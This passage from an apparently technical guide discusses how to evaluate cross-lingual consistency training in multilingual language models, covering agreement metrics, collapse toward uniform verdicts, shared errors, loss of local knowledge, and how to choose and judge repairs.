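The hypothetical test below has 200 questions on which people strongly agree, arranged in 100 pairs. Each pair tells the same story twice, with one fact changed so that the action is acceptable in one version and unacceptable in the other. For the Jensen-Shannon row, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to each verdict it chooses.

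| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, English and Hindi | 75% | 91% |
| RankC | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Average Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| "Not acceptable" in English / Hindi | 50% / 55% | 95% / 95% |
| Correct in English / Hindi | 82% / 75% | 51% / 50% |
| Pairs with both versions right, in English | 68 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

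After training, the model answered "not acceptable" in both languages to 181 of the 200 questions. Exact agreement, RankC and Jensen-Shannon divergence all improved, but kappa fell almost to zero and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. A team that looked only at the first three measures would wrongly think that the training had worked.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* reports a similar result with INCLINE, a method that shifts a model's internal states in weaker languages toward those in a stronger one while the model runs. The researchers fitted it on factual questions and applied it to the Aya model on the general knowledge exam. The model then chose nearly the same letter for every question. RankC rose by 26.5 points, while accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about 25 percent, which is chance on four options.

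Evasive verdicts can raise agreement in the same way. If "it depends" becomes much more common in every language, the team should check how often it appears on questions that give all the facts, where it should be rare. Counting refusals and unusable answers as separate labels makes a similar rise in them visible.

### When both languages are wrong

Two languages can share an error without favouring one verdict. In that case the verdicts stay balanced and kappa may rise, so only an outside standard reveals the problem. Lim and colleagues measure shared errors with what they call negative transfer:

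$$\text{negative transfer from English to Hindi} = \frac{\text{questions with the same wrong answer in both}}{\text{questions answered wrongly in English}}$$

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model was wrong on 20 in English, and 15 of those were also wrong in Hindi, so negative transfer was 0.75. Copying every English verdict into Hindi raises it to 1.00. Lim and colleagues note that any fully consistent model that still makes mistakes has a negative transfer of 1.00, so the number of shared errors is a better warning sign than negative transfer. Copying raises that number from 15 to 20, because five correct Hindi answers become wrong. If training instead reduced the errors to the same eight questions in both languages, negative transfer would also be 1.00, but the model would have improved.

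Moral verdicts can share a bias across languages too. Li and colleagues compared their 13 models with the human labels for each set of dilemmas. People found the narrator at fault in 53.6 percent of the Reddit dilemmas, but the models did so in only 39.6 percent on average. On the Chinese-origin dilemmas, the figures were 50.0 percent for people and 29.7 percent for the models. All 13 models were more lenient than the labels on the Chinese set, and 12 were on the Reddit set. An agreement loss could bring a model's English and Chinese verdicts together without reducing this leniency. Agreement between languages therefore gives no reason to think the verdicts are right, though the gap doesn't prove that the models are wrong, since Reddit voters aren't a representative sample of humanity.

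### How much local knowledge does alignment cost?

Liu and colleagues warn that strict consistency could erase legitimate variation between languages and cultures, and they ask future researchers to distinguish this variation from unwanted inconsistency. Their main tests could not detect whether legitimate variation had been lost, because each question had the same correct answer in every language.

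Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) looked for the loss directly in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*. They applied four alignment methods to Gemma 12B and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They used Global MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different regions. They removed phrases such as "in Greece" from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer the place from the language.

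All four methods raised the average exam score and lowered the BLEnD score. A preference method called CLO, which trains the model to reply in the language of the prompt, gained 1.9 points on the exam and lost 3.4 on BLEnD. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same translated conversations gained 0.9 points but lost the least on BLEnD, so the training objective affected the results as well as the data did. When asked in other languages, the models also chose answers associated with the United States or Britain more often as training went on.

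Part of this loss probably comes from a change in the model's guess about where the user is. Han and colleagues averaged the difference between the model's internal states with and without the place named, then added that average back when the place was missing. For the model with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the BLEnD score from 46.9 to 48.1 percent. The gain suggests the model still had some of the local knowledge but no longer took the language as a cue to use it. But the models trained with stronger alignment methods recovered less, and Han and colleagues conclude that some of the loss is permanent.

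To find out why accuracy on local questions fell after training, a team can ask each question twice, once with the place named and once without. If accuracy fell only when the place is missing, the model has changed its guess about location. This is a bigger problem if the model silently assumes the user lives in the United States than if it asks where they live. If accuracy also fell when the place is named, the model has lost knowledge or the ability to use it.

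*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* found smaller losses, also without naming places. On GeoMLAMA, a set of questions about local facts and customs, English-anchored pairs changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.0 points, and the worst result for DCO was a fall of 2.6 points. The researchers also tested DCO on BLEnD with free-text answers, using three models and three training sets. In seven of the nine combinations, accuracy outside English changed by less than one point. Both exceptions involved Gemma, and the larger change was a fall of 4.3 points. Han and colleagues tested only Gemma, so the losses they found may be larger than those in other models.

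The free-text answers also became more similar across languages in nearly every combination. This isn't necessarily an improvement on questions about local life, where the right answers may differ.

Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, tried to use agreement to spread local knowledge. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions about a culture several times in English and in the local language. They took the language with the more uniform answers as the more reliable one, translated its most typical answer, and trained the other language on that. The table gives BLEnD scores:

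| Language of the questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| English, all 16 regions | 53.6 | 58.9 |
| Local languages, all 16 regions | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| Local languages, without the UK and US | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Chinese (China) | 60.1 | 55.7 |
| Amharic (Ethiopia) | 4.2 | 1.7 |

The English scores rose for every region. Choosing the more uniform language mattered, since a random choice brought the English average to only 55.9. The local-language average stayed flat, but scores fell in nine of the 14 regions outside the UK and US. Soegeng and colleagues attribute these losses to a shortage of training data in languages such as Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese, though that may not explain the loss in Chinese, which was the largest.

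All three studies concern facts and customs. None measured whether alignment changed legal or moral verdicts, so a team working on those would need its own pairs of questions whose answers should differ. For the membership question, the team could count, separately in each language, how often the model gives the right verdict for both California and China. If that count falls while agreement between languages rises, training has erased a difference between legal systems.

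### When the labels match but the reasons conflict

After training, the model's English and Hindi answers might both allow the employee to warn the colleague, but for conflicting reasons. The English answer might give the reason that the danger outweighs the promise, which treats the promise as binding unless something more serious outweighs it, while the Hindi answer gives the reason that a promise to a manager never binds anyone.

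Changing the facts reveals the conflict. If the machine only makes a faint hum and the colleague is in no danger, the English argument no longer justifies breaking the promise but the Hindi one still does, so a model that actually follows these arguments will give different verdicts in the two languages. This test is more reliable than reading the explanations alone, because a model's stated reasons may not determine its verdict. Differences in emphasis are harmless if the verdicts keep matching as the facts change.

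For a larger set of dilemmas, a team can adapt the method that Li and colleagues used to estimate how much each moral consideration counted:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{harsh})}{1 - P(\text{harsh})} = b_0 + \sum_d b_d\,x_d$$

Each x<sub>d</sub> is a score from −2 to 2 for a consideration in the story, such as harm or loyalty. The intercept b<sub>0</sub> reflects the model's general severity, and each b<sub>d</sub> reflects the weight of one consideration. The team would fit the formula in each language before and after training. If only b<sub>0</sub> changes in Hindi, the model has become harsher or more lenient overall in that language. If the weight on loyalty shrinks, training has made loyalty count less in Hindi verdicts. The method describes only averages. In Li and colleagues' study, the scores also came from five of the 13 language models being tested, which they acknowledge could make the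 analysis circular. Bilingual readers should therefore check a sample of scores and answers.

### Which repair to make

The team should remove a question if the question itself is faulty, for example because it leaves out the country, contains a mistranslation or concerns a real local difference. Bilingual reviewers can find such questions fastest by reading the training items whose verdicts changed most. The team should then retrain from the original model, because deleting a question doesn't undo what the model learned from it.

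**Changing the target** is worth considering when the questions are sound but the languages converge on a wrong verdict. Comparing the saved targets with the lawyers' verdicts or the survey answers will show whether the targets were wrong from the start. If 95 percent of them were "not acceptable", the collapse in the table above would be expected. If they were balanced and mostly correct, replacing them won't help, and the team should look at the loss, the answer format and the length of training.

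**Lowering the agreement weight** makes sense when the targets are right but the model slowly loses something else, such as local knowledge or the right verdicts on easy questions. A high share of changed answers in the anchor language is another reason to lower it. The team can train copies at several weights and plot each copy's change in accuracy on shared questions against its change on local questions. Han and colleagues used such a plot to compare methods. A small validation set is enough to choose the weight, as Liu and colleagues suggest for the strengths in DCO.

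The team should stop training when performance on the held-out questions peaks and then falls. It should save copies of the model during training so it can return to the best one. It should also set limits in advance, for example that no language may lose more than two points on the questions where people strongly agree. If training breaks the limit within a few steps at every weight, the team should keep the original model. The team should also stop when most of the remaining disagreements are on questions that people dispute, since further training would mainly push a split verdict toward unanimity.

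The team chooses a repair by looking at test results, so the repair can become tailored to the test questions as well as to the model. It is best to choose repairs using half of the questions and leave the other half unused until the end.

### What would count as improvement

For legal questions that name a place, a team can say that the model improved if it gives the lawyer-checked verdict more often in the weaker languages and no less often in the stronger ones. The gain should appear on the unopened questions, in free-text answers and with a new translator. It should also exceed the gain in the control run, and the model should still change its verdict when the law changes. The same standard works for moral questions on which people strongly agree, with survey answers in place of the lawyer-checked verdicts.

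No score can show that 0.60 is a better verdict than 0.40 on the confidentiality dilemma, but the team could support narrower claims. It could show that the model now gets the facts of the case right in Hindi, or that its probabilities are closer to the answers of a specific group of people. It could also ask bilingual judges to compare old and new answers without knowing which is which, and to rate how well each deals with the promise and the danger. If the judges prefer the new answers whether or not they agree with the verdict, the model's advice has probably improved.

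If only agreement rose, the team can still report that two employees in the same factory who ask in different languages are now more likely to get the same advice. That has some value, but both may be getting bad advice.
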